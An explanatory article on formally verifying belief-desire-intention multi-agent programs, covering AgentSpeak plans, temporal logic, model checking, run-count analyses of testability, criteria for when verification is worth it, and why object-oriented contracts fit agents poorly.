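# Formal verification of multi-agent systems: why checking agent programs differs from checking object-oriented software

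## What agent programs and formal verification are

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a computer system meets a stated requirement in every possible run. An agent is a program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in the same environment and communicate. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) reports that multi-agent systems have done well in online trading, space missions, disaster response and air traffic control. In some of these uses a wrong decision can kill people, and good results in trials are not enough assurance because the system may later face a situation that nobody tested.

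For most software, it is enough to establish what the program does. Dennis and colleagues hold that for an agent, one must also establish why it acted, meaning what it believed at the time and what it was trying to achieve. This requires "believe" and "intend" to have definite meanings inside a program, and they do, though those meanings are fairly modest.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

People in computing use the word "agent" loosely. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, thought the word had become meaningless without a particular definition, and defined an agent as anything whose state one chooses to view as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Even a light switch fits this definition, if one views it as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants current. Shoham points out that this description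 isn't wrong but doesn't help, because everybody already has a simpler account of how a switch works. Mental terms are useful only when a system is complicated enough that the mechanical account is hard to follow.

The most common design for such agents is belief-desire-intention (BDI). A BDI agent has a belief base, which is the set of statements it currently treats as true about itself and its environment. If the belief base contains `dirty(room1)`, the agent believes that room 1 is dirty, which implies nothing about consciousness. Beliefs come from percepts (facts available to the agent's sensors), the agent's own reasoning and messages from other agents. They may be partial or wrong, as *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) notes. A sensor can miss something, or the environment can change before the agent checks it again.

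A goal is a state of affairs that the agent is to bring about. (A "desire" in BDI is nearly the same, except that desires may conflict with one another.) A plan is a recipe for reaching a goal. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), in most BDI systems the plans exist before the agent starts, and the agent chooses among them without working out new ones. An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing, together with the plan it has chosen.

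Storing intentions saves an agent program from having to work out the best action afresh from its current beliefs and goals at every moment. Rao and Georgeff explained why this matters in *BDI Agents* (1995), using the example of OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. One of those agents put the arriving aircraft into a landing order. If it recalculated the order every time the wind changed, the calculation would use up the time available for acting, and the wind might shift again before it finished. But if it never recalculated, it would end up directing aircraft towards landing times they could not meet.

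Storing the chosen course of action lets an agent keep to it through small changes and reconsider it only when a change may matter. The OASIS agent kept to its schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed in order or that the next one could no longer make its landing time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still make its time, the agent kept the same schedule. Rao and Georgeff state explicitly that their argument assumes the system can tell at once when a change may be big enough to matter.

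### How a goal becomes an intention

Take a robot that cleans rooms, an example from Dennis and colleagues. Its programmer might give it the following plan, written here in the notation of AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language that dates from 1996:

```
+!clean : dirty(Room) <- !goto(Room); !vacuum(Room).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event that makes the plan relevant. Here it is the arrival (`+`) of the goal (`!`) to clean. The part between the colon and the arrow is the guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs. The part after the arrow is the body, the steps to take. `Room` is capitalized because it is a variable. When the robot receives the goal to clean and believes some room is dirty, it goes to that room and vacuums it.

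Suppose the belief base contains `dirty(room1)` and somebody gives the robot the goal to clean. The robot now has a goal but no intention, because it has not yet chosen how to achieve the goal. The interpreter, which is the software that executes the agent's code, searches the available plans for one whose trigger matches. It finds this plan and checks the guard against the belief base. `dirty(Room)` matches `dirty(room1)`, so `Room` stands for room 1 in the rest of the plan. The interpreter then puts the filled-in body (go to room 1, vacuum room 1) on a stack of things to do, which makes the goal an intention.

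Going to room 1 is also a goal and needs its own plan: work out a route, follow it, and enter the room. Those steps go on top of the stack, and the vacuuming stays underneath until they are finished.

If the robot had believed that no room was dirty, the guard would have failed. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of AgentSpeak in which the interpreter discards an event if no plan applies to it, so a robot with a faulty dirt sensor could drop its only job and stand still. A careful programmer writes more plans. Dennis and colleagues give one for a robot that is about to go and vacuum a room without believing that the room is dirty. The plan replaces those steps with the goal of finding a dirty room.

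All of this happens inside a loop called the reasoning cycle. In the version that Bordini and colleagues use, the agent begins each cycle by reading a message from its mailbox. It then updates its beliefs, adding new percepts and deleting beliefs that the percepts no longer support. Next it takes the oldest waiting event and looks for a plan to deal with it. Last, it picks one intention and carries out a single step of it. An agent with several intentions rotates among them, so between entering room 1 and starting to vacuum, it may read messages, update its beliefs about which rooms are dirty and do part of another job. It is hard to be sure from reading the plans alone that such an agent will behave as expected in all circumstances.

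### States, runs and temporal logic

A state is a snapshot of the whole system at one moment. It consists of every agent's beliefs, intentions and unread messages, plus the condition of the environment. A run is a sequence of states that begins with the initial state and may go on forever.

The same program can run in many different ways. Agents work at different speeds, so their steps can interleave in different orders, and the environment can also vary. Bordini and colleagues studied two robots on a five-by-five grid, one that collects garbage and one that burns it. They placed two pieces of garbage at random and let the collecting robot's arm fail up to twice before it gripped a piece. In one of their checks, this system had 333,413 states.

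Requirements on runs need to express time, which temporal logic does mainly with four operators. In the examples, `signal` means that a start signal arrives, and `docked` means that the robot is in its charging dock.

| Operator | Name | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ | always | `□ ¬on_stairs` | The robot is never on the stairs. |
| ◇ | eventually | `◇ clean(room1)` | At some point room 1 is clean. |
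| U | until | `docked U signal` | The robot stays docked until the signal arrives, and the signal does arrive. |
| R | release | `signal R docked` | The robot stays docked up to and including the moment the signal arrives; if no signal ever arrives, it stays docked for ever. |

A program satisfies one of these formulas only if all its runs do. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a run satisfies `◇ clean(room1)` however late the robot cleans room 1. Authors also differ on the order of the two sides of R. Dennis and colleagues write them the other way round, so copying a formula from one paper into another paper's tool can change its meaning without the user noticing.

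A formula can combine these operators. For example, `□(signal → ◇ clean(room1))` means that whenever the signal arrives, room 1 is clean then or at some later point. For agents, the statements inside a formula may also concern beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example of an agent that will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The formula `◇ B(robot, at_goal)` expresses this, with B for "believes". It differs from `◇ at_goal` because a robot with a broken position sensor could satisfy the formula about belief while standing in the wrong room.

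### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

Testing means running the program in chosen situations and comparing what happens with what should happen. It is fast and needs no formal logic, but even a thousand successful tests don't show what the program will do in a situation nobody tried. With agents, a failure may depend on one robot being half a second slower than another.

Model checking is an automatic search through all the states a system can reach. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, whose 1981 papers founded the field, describe it in their Turing lecture *Model Checking* (2009) as an algorithmic way to determine whether a model of a system satisfies a formula of temporal logic. To check a requirement written as such a formula, the checker negates it and searches for a run that satisfies the negation. If the requirement is `◇ clean(room1)`, the negation is `□ ¬clean(room1)`, and the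 checker searches for a run in which room 1 is never clean. One such run refutes the requirement. If an exhaustive search finds none, this proves that every run meets the requirement.

The checker can handle endless runs if the number of different states is finite, because a run that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state. When the checker reaches a state it has already visited, it goes back to the last choice it has not fully explored and tries another branch.

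A run that violates the property is a counterexample. Suppose that the cleaning robot has only the plan above, that its interpreter discards events no plan applies to, and that its dirt sensor can miss dirt. A checker given `◇ clean(room1)` could then return a run in which room 1 is dirty and the robot receives a goal to clean it. The sensor misses the dirt, so `dirty(room1)` never enters the belief base. The plan's guard therefore fails, the interpreter discards the goal, and the room stays dirty forever. A programmer can go through the run state by state to see where it went wrong.

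The search can take a lot of computing time and memory because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system. This problem is known as state-space explosion, and it means that a search that is easy for two agents may be infeasible for ten.

Theorem proving means deriving the requirement from a logical description of the system. Like model checking, it covers every run, but the proof does not have to visit states one at a time, so it can also handle systems with infinitely many states. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues wrote that theorem proving was only partly automatic and often very costly, since it usually required experts. They wanted an automatic and definite answer for practical agent programs, so they chose model checking.

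### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, the written list of requirements, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people need. A model checker does only verification, though it can reveal validation problems by accident.

The garbage robot example from Bordini and colleagues includes a case of each. In an early version of the program, the collecting robot's plan for reacting to garbage had an empty guard, when it should have required the robot to be searching. The robot therefore reacted to any garbage it passed while it was already delivering a piece. The model checker revealed the problem. The fault was in the program, and adding the guard fixed it.

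The check failed for one requirement that had looked obviously right: whenever the collecting robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. In the counterexample, the collecting robot drops the last piece of garbage at the incinerator, and the other robot burns it immediately. The collecting robot has not yet updated its beliefs, so it still believes there is garbage where it stands, but there will never be garbage at the incinerator again. Both robots had behaved as anyone would want, so the requirement needed rewriting. The team's other five requirements passed.

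That mistake was found because the check failed. A wrong requirement that the program happens to satisfy is worse, because the checker reports a pass and produces no counterexample that would prompt anyone to recheck the requirement.

### How the two fields met

The BDI design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published one of the first logical accounts of intention in 1990, and Rao and Georgeff developed a family of BDI logics from 1991. Shoham coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989 and described the idea at length in 1993, presenting it as a specialisation of object-oriented programming.

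Also in 1993, Rao and Georgeff published algorithms for model checking BDI logics, but Bordini and colleagues observe that this work offered no method for deriving a model from an actual program. Checkers that start from the agent's code arrived in 2002 for MABLE, a simple C-like language with added beliefs, desires and intentions, and in 2003 for AgentSpeak. Each worked for only one language. By 2011, Dennis and colleagues had a system that could check programs in several BDI languages, as well as agents written in different languages working together.

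## Deciding whether an agent system needs formal verification

Model checking an agent program takes too much work to be sensible for every project. Developers have to write the requirements in temporal logic, which takes training, and often have to simplify the model several times before the checker can finish exploring its states. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) lists both as drawbacks of model checking, in a comparison of ways to generate tests for robots that work with people. The effort is easiest to justify when a wrong decision could do serious harm, nobody could stop it, and tests can't cover enough of what the program might do.

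### What a wrong decision would cost

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) grades systems by how much a person still has to do. Under partial autonomy, the system has full control, but an operator must watch it and be ready to step in immediately. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave it alone, at least in some circumstances, such as within a certain area. The system can then act on a bad decision that the tests didn't cover and that a watching operator could have caught.

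The need for formal verification depends on what actions the system takes. Fisher and colleagues are most concerned with systems that make their own decisions about safety-critical actions, meaning those whose failure could kill people, badly damage property or harm the environment. A vacuum cleaner that skips a room, by contrast, is only a nuisance. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues similarly contrast agents that search the internet, which have few goals, with agents that control spacecraft, assist in health care or run industrial processes. People usually expect the latter to be dependable and secure.

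A regulator may also require assurance, even if the developer sees no need for it. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. That body relies on standards, which are documents explaining how to show compliance. In 2020 most standards contained little or nothing about autonomy, and nobody could turn the written standards into formal specifications for a tool to check. A proof is therefore not enough for certification, but it does give the developer evidence about situations that the tests left out. It can also cover the agent's reasons, which a regulator sometimes needs to know.

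### Where testing has been enough

*Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) describes two industrial cases, taken from an earlier survey, with different outcomes. In one, agents negotiated with each other, and nobody had proved that the negotiation could never get stuck in a loop. The developers ran practical experiments and accepted the results. In the other, an agent system for steel production did very well in every test, but releasing it would have required testing every steel recipe with every possible configuration of cooling boxes.

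Winikoff doubts that testing is enough in general. Agents can have the same timing errors as any programs running side by side, and each agent can also change its approach as circumstances change. Even if two agents each carry out a fixed sequence of ten steps, those steps can interleave in 184,756 orders.

### Counting the runs of an agent program

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, ignored timing and asked how many different runs a single agent with a single goal can have. They treated a set of tests as adequate only if it exercises every path through the program. This standard, all-paths coverage, is impractical for most software because a loop creates infinitely many paths, but their main model has no loops. They chose this standard because a plan may work when the agent tries it first but go wrong after another plan has failed halfway and changed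 the agent's surroundings.

An agent program can be represented as a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its subgoals. The agent needs only one plan to achieve a goal, so the number of ways to achieve the goal is the sum of the numbers of ways to complete each of its plans. Completing a plan requires achieving all of its subgoals, so the number of ways to complete it is found by multiplying together the numbers of ways to achieve each subgoal.

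Suppose every goal has *j* plans, every plan above the bottom layer has *k* subgoals, and the tree has *d* layers of goals. If nothing ever fails, the number of runs is:

```
n(0) = 1
n(d) = j × n(d−1)^k
```

With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, this gives:

```
n(1) = 2 × 1²   = 2
n(2) = 2 × 2²   = 8
n(3) = 2 × 8²   = 128
n(4) = 2 × 128² = 32,768
```

A team could run 128 tests in an afternoon, and a computer could manage 32,768. But these figures assume that every action works.

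### What failure handling adds

Many BDI platforms respond to a failed plan by trying another one that applies, and give up on the goal only when no untried plan is left. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of an agent that wants to go home. It walks to the station and finds that the trains are delayed. It can't cycle because it is raining, so it tries to catch a bus. If the buses are on strike and the rain has stopped, it may then cycle.

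The smallest case is one goal with two plans, each consisting of a single action, *a* or *b*. If nothing can fail, there are two runs. If either action may fail and the agent then tries the other, there are six:

- *a* succeeds
- *a* fails, *b* succeeds
- *a* fails, *b* fails
- *b* succeeds
- *b* fails, *a* succeeds
- *b* fails, *a* fails

Four of these achieve the goal and two don't.

The next layer, which can still be counted by hand, is a goal with two plans. Each plan consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and a final action, and each subgoal is a copy of the six-run goal above. A plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps, in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 ways respectively, for a total of 31. The middle action, for instance, can fail after any of the four ways the first subgoal can succeed. The goal succeeds if the plan tried first works, in 2 × 16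 = 32 ways, or if that plan fails and the other works, in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways, for a total of 1,024 successful runs. Both plans can fail in 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 ways.

| Layers of goals | Runs if nothing can fail | Successful runs with failure handling | Failed runs with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.3 trillion | about 18.2 trillion |

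The three-layer program is small, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. At a thousand tests a second, trying each of its runs once would take nearly 800 years. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected agent programs to have many runs, but they hadn't expected failure handling to account for so many of them.

Turning off failure handling would reduce the number of possible runs, but the agent would fail far more often. For a three-layer program with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, in which each action fails 5% of the time, the calculated failure rate for the top goal is 72% without failure handling and 0.81% with it. With failure handling on, most of the possible runs end in failure, but the agent rarely follows one of them, so ordinary trials will seldom show what happens when it does.

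Real programs aren't as regular as these trees, and Winikoff and Cranefield call their assumptions "clearly unrealistic". To check their model, they built two small trees on JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and forced the software through every choice. This produced exactly the runs that the model predicted. They also counted the runs of a system for managing business processes at Daimler, whose tree had 57 goals. It had 294,912 runs if nothing failed. With failure handling, it had between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ successful runs, depending on how many actions Winikoff and Cranefield assumed in each of the lowest plans. The Daimler developers had defined ten test scenarios and reported that one of their big challenges was getting the plans' conditions right for all ten at once.

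The counts don't apply to every BDI language. Jason, an implementation of AgentSpeak, leaves failure-handling plans to the programmer, so the number of runs depends on what the programmer writes.

### Comparison with ordinary programs

Ordinary programs can also have far too many paths to test, so Winikoff and Cranefield used procedural programs as a baseline. They calculated the largest number of paths a program of a given size could have if it contained only single statements, sequences and if-then-else choices, again without loops. With 62 statements, the maximum is 3²⁰ × 2, or about 7 billion, paths, reached by twenty three-way choices in a row followed by one two-way choice. The agent program with 62 actions has roughly 3,500 times as many.

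Few procedural programs come near the maximum number of paths for their size. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of twelve paths, and the average is about 4.4.

The procedural programs in this comparison had no exception handling, which is the nearest ordinary equivalent to trying another plan after a failure. Winikoff (2017) added it in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, and agent programs still had more paths, even when he allowed absurd procedural programs made up of nested exception handlers.

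### A weaker standard for tests

Winikoff's 2017 paper also replaced all-paths coverage with branch coverage, which requires only that the tests take every branch at least once. This reduces the number of tests to one that a computer can handle. In the table below, the last column gives the most tests that a procedural program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements were exception handlers. In field studies of object-oriented programs, the share was between 0.25% and 1%.

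| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Layers | Actions | Possible runs | Tests for branch coverage | Procedural program of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

By this standard, agent programs look only somewhat harder to test than ordinary ones, and in one of the four cases they look easier. Failure handling also no longer matters much, because switching it off hardly reduces the number of tests.

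Winikoff regards branch coverage as a minimum. It can miss failures that occur only when certain branches are combined. Suppose the cleaning robot can reach a room by a short route or a long one, and can then vacuum it quickly or thoroughly. A test of the short route with thorough vacuuming and a test of the long route with quick vacuuming together cover every branch. Both can pass even if the long route followed by thorough vacuuming drains the battery and strands the robot.

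### Do more runs mean more faults?

The three-layer program has 25 trillion possible runs but only 42 plans, so it has far fewer places to go wrong than it has runs. A mistake in one plan's guard will show up in every run where that guard gives the wrong answer, possibly billions of them, and a modest set of tests would probably catch it. The path counts in Winikoff's testability papers measure how many tests complete coverage would require, but neither paper measures how many faults a smaller set would miss.

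The counts are therefore a weak argument against testing when faults occur within single plans, but a much better one when faults come from combinations of plans, as with the robot's battery, because the number of combinations grows so fast. Agents are prone to such faults because their early actions in a run change the conditions for later ones.

The same growth can also defeat a model checker. Mendez and Kampik (2025) argue in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* that model checking a multi-agent system can be as intractable as testing it thoroughly. The warning is fair, but the number of runs can overstate the checker's task, because a checker doesn't start again when two runs reach the same state. In the three-layer program, each subgoal of a top-level plan can succeed in 1,024 ways, so covering every path through the first and second subgoals means covering over a million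 combinations. If all 1,024 ways of achieving the first leave the agent and its environment in the same state, a checker needs to explore the second only once. If each way leaves the agent with different beliefs, the checker has to explore the second 1,024 times.

Winikoff and Cranefield add that a proof about a subgoal covers every situation in which the agent might attempt it, so developers can combine proofs about separate subgoals. Tests don't combine in this way, because it is hard to be sure they covered every situation. However, Winikoff and Cranefield judged in 2014 that model checkers for agent programs could handle only quite small systems.

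Checking only part of the system can keep the problem small. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) verify the component that makes the decisions. The usual alternative was to model the whole system as a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete choices with continuous quantities such as speed. They found that this approach scales poorly as the choices become more complicated.

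Theorem proving is the alternative, but it takes effort and can require restrictive assumptions. Mendez and Kampik used Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, to show that changing an item in a list leaves the list the same length. They chose this example partly because even such a simple fact took some effort to prove. In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, Jensen outlined a proof that an agent sent to fetch one red block will come to believe it has collected it. He had to assume that nothing else acts in the environment, that every action has a single predictable result, and that the agent knows everything about its surroundings at the start. Few systems that need a proof would satisfy all of these assumptions.

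### Faults that a proof of the program would miss

A proof helps only if the program is a likely source of harm. Winikoff's 2010 paper cites an analysis of about 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers up to 1992. Poor interaction between people and computers caused more than 90% of them, and physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused another 4%. Software bugs caused at most 3%, or 30 deaths: two from a radiation therapy machine and 28 from a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an attack. These figures are old, and they may understate the danger from software that acts without an operator, where operator error can't contribute. They are still a good reason to look at the whole system before verifying its code.

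Even with a proof, an agent program still needs testing. Winikoff wrote an informal proof that a waste-collecting robot would always clean its grid, and then ran the program. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that the robot's beliefs about rubbish were correct. When he started the robot with a false belief that there was rubbish at some location, it went there and kept trying to pick up the nonexistent rubbish forever.

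Methods for testing agents have also continued to develop. In *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff adapt the common practice in mainstream software of writing tests for the expected behaviour before writing the code.

### Criteria for deciding

The following questions are ordered from easiest to hardest to answer. Answering the first two can be enough to decide whether the system needs formal verification, without analyzing the program.

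1. **What is the worst that one wrong decision could do?** If the result would be mild or easy to undo, test the system and fix problems as they appear.
2. **Could something else stop the decision in time?** This might be an operator, a second system that double-checks, or a physical limit. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that nobody can guarantee how a human pilot will behave in every situation either, which is one reason for having a co-pilot. A reliable safeguard can be cheaper than a proof.
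3. **How many runs are there, and does history matter?** Draw the tree of goals and plans and count, including failures. If there are a few hundred runs, test them all, with varied data, because the same path can work for one value and fail for another. If there are billions but the parts hardly affect one another, branch coverage may be enough. If early actions change what later ones can do, it probably isn't.
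4. **Can anybody state the requirement exactly?** "The robot always cleans every room" is false if a door can be locked. Until someone has worked out what the robot should do then, there is nothing useful to prove.
5. **Can the decision-making be separated from the rest?** A checker has a much better chance with a few dozen plans than with those plans plus the motors, sensors and weather.

The first question is enough to exclude an agent that searches the internet for cheap flights and only reports what it finds. The Daimler system has an enormous number of runs, but a wrong step in a business process will usually reach an employee who can query it, so testing and human review are reasonable. A wrong decision by an unmanned aircraft flying itself through civilian airspace could kill people, and there may be no time for anyone on the ground to intervene. What the aircraft can safely do next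 also depends on the fuel it has used and the manoeuvres it has already made. If its developers can separate the decision-making from the flight controls and state precisely what it must never do, they have a strong case for formally verifying the decision-making, along with testing the whole aircraft extensively.

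## How agent programs differ from object-oriented programs

An object is a program unit that holds data and runs its public methods whenever other code calls them. A cleaning robot, for example, might be an object that stores a battery level and a position and has a public method `vacuum`. Tools for verifying object-oriented programs have existed for years and have handled parts of Java's own library. They also work well for some parts of an agent program, but they rely on assumptions that don't hold for the rest.

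### How object-oriented software is verified

The usual approach gives each method a contract. The precondition is what the caller must make true before the call, and the postcondition is what the method must make true by the time it finishes. Java programmers can write contracts as comments in the Java Modeling Language (JML). Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt (2026), in *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification*, give a contract for a method that swaps two elements of an array. With more descriptive names and a different layout, it is:

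```
/*@ public normal_behavior
  @ requires 0 <= first && first < items.length;
  @ requires 0 <= second && second < items.length;
  @ assignable items[*];
  @ ensures  items[first] == \old(items[second]);
  @ ensures  items[second] == \old(items[first]);
  @ ensures  (\forall int n; 0 <= n && n < items.length;
  @     n == first || n == second || items[n] == \old(items[n]));
  @*/
public void swap(int[] items, int first, int second)
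```

The `requires` lines give the precondition that `first` and `second` must be valid positions in the array. The `ensures` lines give the postcondition that the two elements have swapped places and every other element is unchanged; `\old` means the value before the call. The `assignable` line lists what the method may change, and `normal_behavior` means that it must not throw an exception, Java's way of signalling an error.

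A class can also have an invariant, a condition on the object's data that each public method may assume when it starts and must restore before it ends. The robot's invariant might be that its battery level is between 0 and 100. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) includes invariants among the usual parts of a contract for KeY, a verification tool for Java.

KeY turns the contract for a method `m` into a formula:

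```
pre → ⟨ res = m(); ⟩ post
```

The angle brackets mean that `m` terminates without an exception and that `post` is true afterwards. KeY works through the code with symbols in place of actual values. When it reaches an if-statement, it splits the proof into one branch where the condition is true and one where it is false, so the proof covers every input.

The great advantage of contracts is that developers can verify methods one at a time. In a sequential program, a correct method called in a state that satisfies its precondition will end in a state that satisfies its postcondition (Nienaltowski, 2008). Anyone verifying a sorting program that calls `swap` can therefore rely on `swap`'s contract and ignore its code.

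A proof can fail because of a flaw in the contract. Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt describe a method that sets the elements of an array to zero up to a given position. Its proof fails because the contract doesn't require that position to be inside the array. A successful proof can also mislead. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that such a proof confirms only that the code is consistent with the contract, which may describe very little of what the method does. If the contract for `swap` lacked its last `ensures` clause, a method that swapped two elements and set all the others to zero would pass verification.

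Some behavior is faulty in almost any program, so a tool can look for it without a full contract. Examples are unhandled exceptions, failed assertions (conditions the programmer attached to particular lines) and deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. *A framework for deadlock detection in core ABS* (2015), for example, presents a check for a concurrent object-oriented language that infers a summary of the dependencies each method's calls create. These checks are worth running on agent programs too, but they don't show that an agent does its job, since a cleaning robot could pass all of them without ever cleaning a room.

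### Shoham's table

Shoham compared object-oriented programming with the agent-oriented kind in a table of five rows:

| | Object-oriented | Agent-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | object | agent |
| What defines the unit's state | unconstrained | beliefs, commitments, capabilities, choices and so on |
| Process of computation | message passing and response methods | message passing and response methods |
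| Types of message | unconstrained | inform, request, offer, promise, decline and so on |
| Constraints on methods | none | honesty, consistency and so on |

Objects and agents both compute by receiving messages and responding to them, but agents are more constrained. An object's state can be any data the programmer likes, while an agent's state has to consist of mental components. The programmer also decides what an object's messages mean, whereas the types of message for agents come from speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or asking. Agents are also limited in how they may respond. A requirement of honesty, for instance, would prevent an agent from informing others of something it doesn't believe.

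Shoham illustrates this with a welding robot called Calvin in a car factory. Calvin promises Alfred, who handles regular orders, to weld ten car bodies that day. Brenda, who handles special orders, later asks it to paint a car, and Calvin refuses because it doesn't know how to paint. She then asks it to commit to welding four more cars, and it refuses because of its promise to Alfred. The first refusal depends on Calvin's capabilities and the second on its commitments, both of which the table lists under state.

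Shoham called agent-oriented programming a specialisation of object-oriented programming because it keeps the general framework and specifies parts that objects leave open. He meant objects in the spirit of Carl Hewitt's Actors, an early model of units that communicate by messages, rather than in the narrower sense common by 1993. He also left out inheritance, which lets one class of objects reuse another's code, because he considered it inessential to both styles.

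If he is right, an agent is an object with extra restrictions, which ought to help a verifier. In an ordinary object, only the programmer knows whether a field called `r1` records that room 1 is dirty, reserved, or already visited by the robot. An agent language, however, defines entries in the belief base, such as `dirty(room1)`, as beliefs. The difficulties come from what agents do with that state, which the table mostly leaves out.

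### Who decides whether an action happens

Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, distinguish agents from objects by how much control each has over its own behaviour. An object can keep its data private, but once it has a public method, other objects can run that method at any time. This is normally harmless because the same people design all the objects in a system to work towards a common goal. Agents may belong to different organisations, so one agent can only request an action, and the agent that receives the request decides whether to perform it.

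Contracts are convenient for verifying object-oriented programs because a caller can assume a method's postcondition holds after the call, but a verifier can't rely on this rule when one agent sends a request to another. Suppose `vacuum` has the postcondition that the room is clean. Code that calls the method on a robot object can assume the room is clean afterwards, but an agent that sends the same request to a robot agent can't, even if the robot's code is perfect, because refusing may be the correct thing to do.

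Braubach and Pokahr, in *Method Calls Not Considered Harmful for Agent Interactions*, give formulas for what the caller can still expect. In simplified notation, they are:

```
¬( invoked ∧ request → ◇ done )
invoked → ◇ result
```

The first formula is meant to express that a call need not lead to the action, and the second that the caller will eventually get either a result or a notice of failure. If a checker applied the first formula to each run, it would require that the call takes place and the action never does, which would rule out every helpful agent. The formula makes sense only as a warning not to assume the implication inside the brackets.

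The second formula can be checked, but it is weak. Braubach and Pokahr's example is an agent that calculates parts of a fractal image and refuses new work while it is busy. Suppose a programmer leaves out a "not", so that the agent accepts work when busy and refuses it when idle. Every caller still gets a reply, so the formula still holds. To catch the mistake, the verifier has to specify when the agent should accept work.

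The property should say that a request eventually leads to the calculation if the agent is idle when it decides on the request. Requiring this for every request made while the agent is idle would be slightly too strong, because requests wait in a queue. By the time the agent considers one, it may have accepted another that arrived earlier, and it would then be right to refuse. The verifier therefore needs access to the decision as well as to the messages.

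### Plans whose assumptions stop being true

Wooldridge and Ciancarini observe that a method with a contract already has a kind of goal, because its postcondition is what the programmer wants it to achieve. But this model assumes that nothing else changes the environment while the method runs, and that the goal remains worth achieving until the method finishes. They argue that agents often work where neither assumption holds, so an agent has to pursue its goals while also reacting to changes. The standard object model doesn't particularly help programmers balance the two, although they can build this behavior themselves.

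A BDI plan resembles a method, with a guard in place of a precondition, but BDI languages don't automatically handle conditions that change after the agent adopts a plan. In AgentSpeak, the guard has to be true only when the agent adopts the plan, according to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025). Suppose a cleaning robot adopts a plan to vacuum room 1 because it believes the room is dirty, and another robot cleans the room while the first is on its way. The first robot may update its beliefs and still vacuum the clean room, because nothing in the plan makes it check the guard again.

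Vacuuming a clean room does little harm, but if the guard were `clear(stairwell)`, the robot could hit somebody who walked onto the stairs after it started down them. A verifier therefore has to show that the guard can't become false while the plan runs, that the plan stays safe if it does, or that the agent will notice and stop in time.

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) propose a partial remedy in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. Each plan gets a goal condition as well as a guard. In every reasoning cycle, the interpreter checks the goal conditions and drops any goal that the agent believes it has achieved, along with its subgoals. With a suitable goal condition, the robot would give up its trip to room 1 once it learned that the room was clean. The stairwell case would still need separate treatment, because there the assumption has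 failed but the goal remains unachieved.

Verification is also harder because one event can trigger several plans. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues describe an agent that asks others to bid for a task and then awards a contract. In ordinary Jason, both the arrival of the last answer and a four-second deadline can trigger the goal of awarding it. The programmer therefore adds a guard that blocks the goal while another award for the same task is in progress. But if the first award finishes before the deadline, the guard no longer blocks a second one, and the agent could award the contract twice unless something else in the plan prevents it. Each plan looks sensible by itself, so a verifier would need to check all of them together against the requirement "never award the same contract twice".

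### Programs that never finish

Wooldridge and Ciancarini's remaining distinction is that every agent has its own thread of control. An ordinary object is inactive until other code calls one of its methods, while an agent keeps observing, updating its state and acting without waiting for a call.

*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* includes a small example in JaKtA, a current BDI language. A drone leads a group of others around a circle, using this plan:

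```
+achieve("move") then {
    execute("circleMovementStep")
    execute("notifyAgent")
    achieve("move")
}
```

The drone moves one step, sends a message to the others, and gives itself the goal to move again, so it has no final state in which to check a postcondition.

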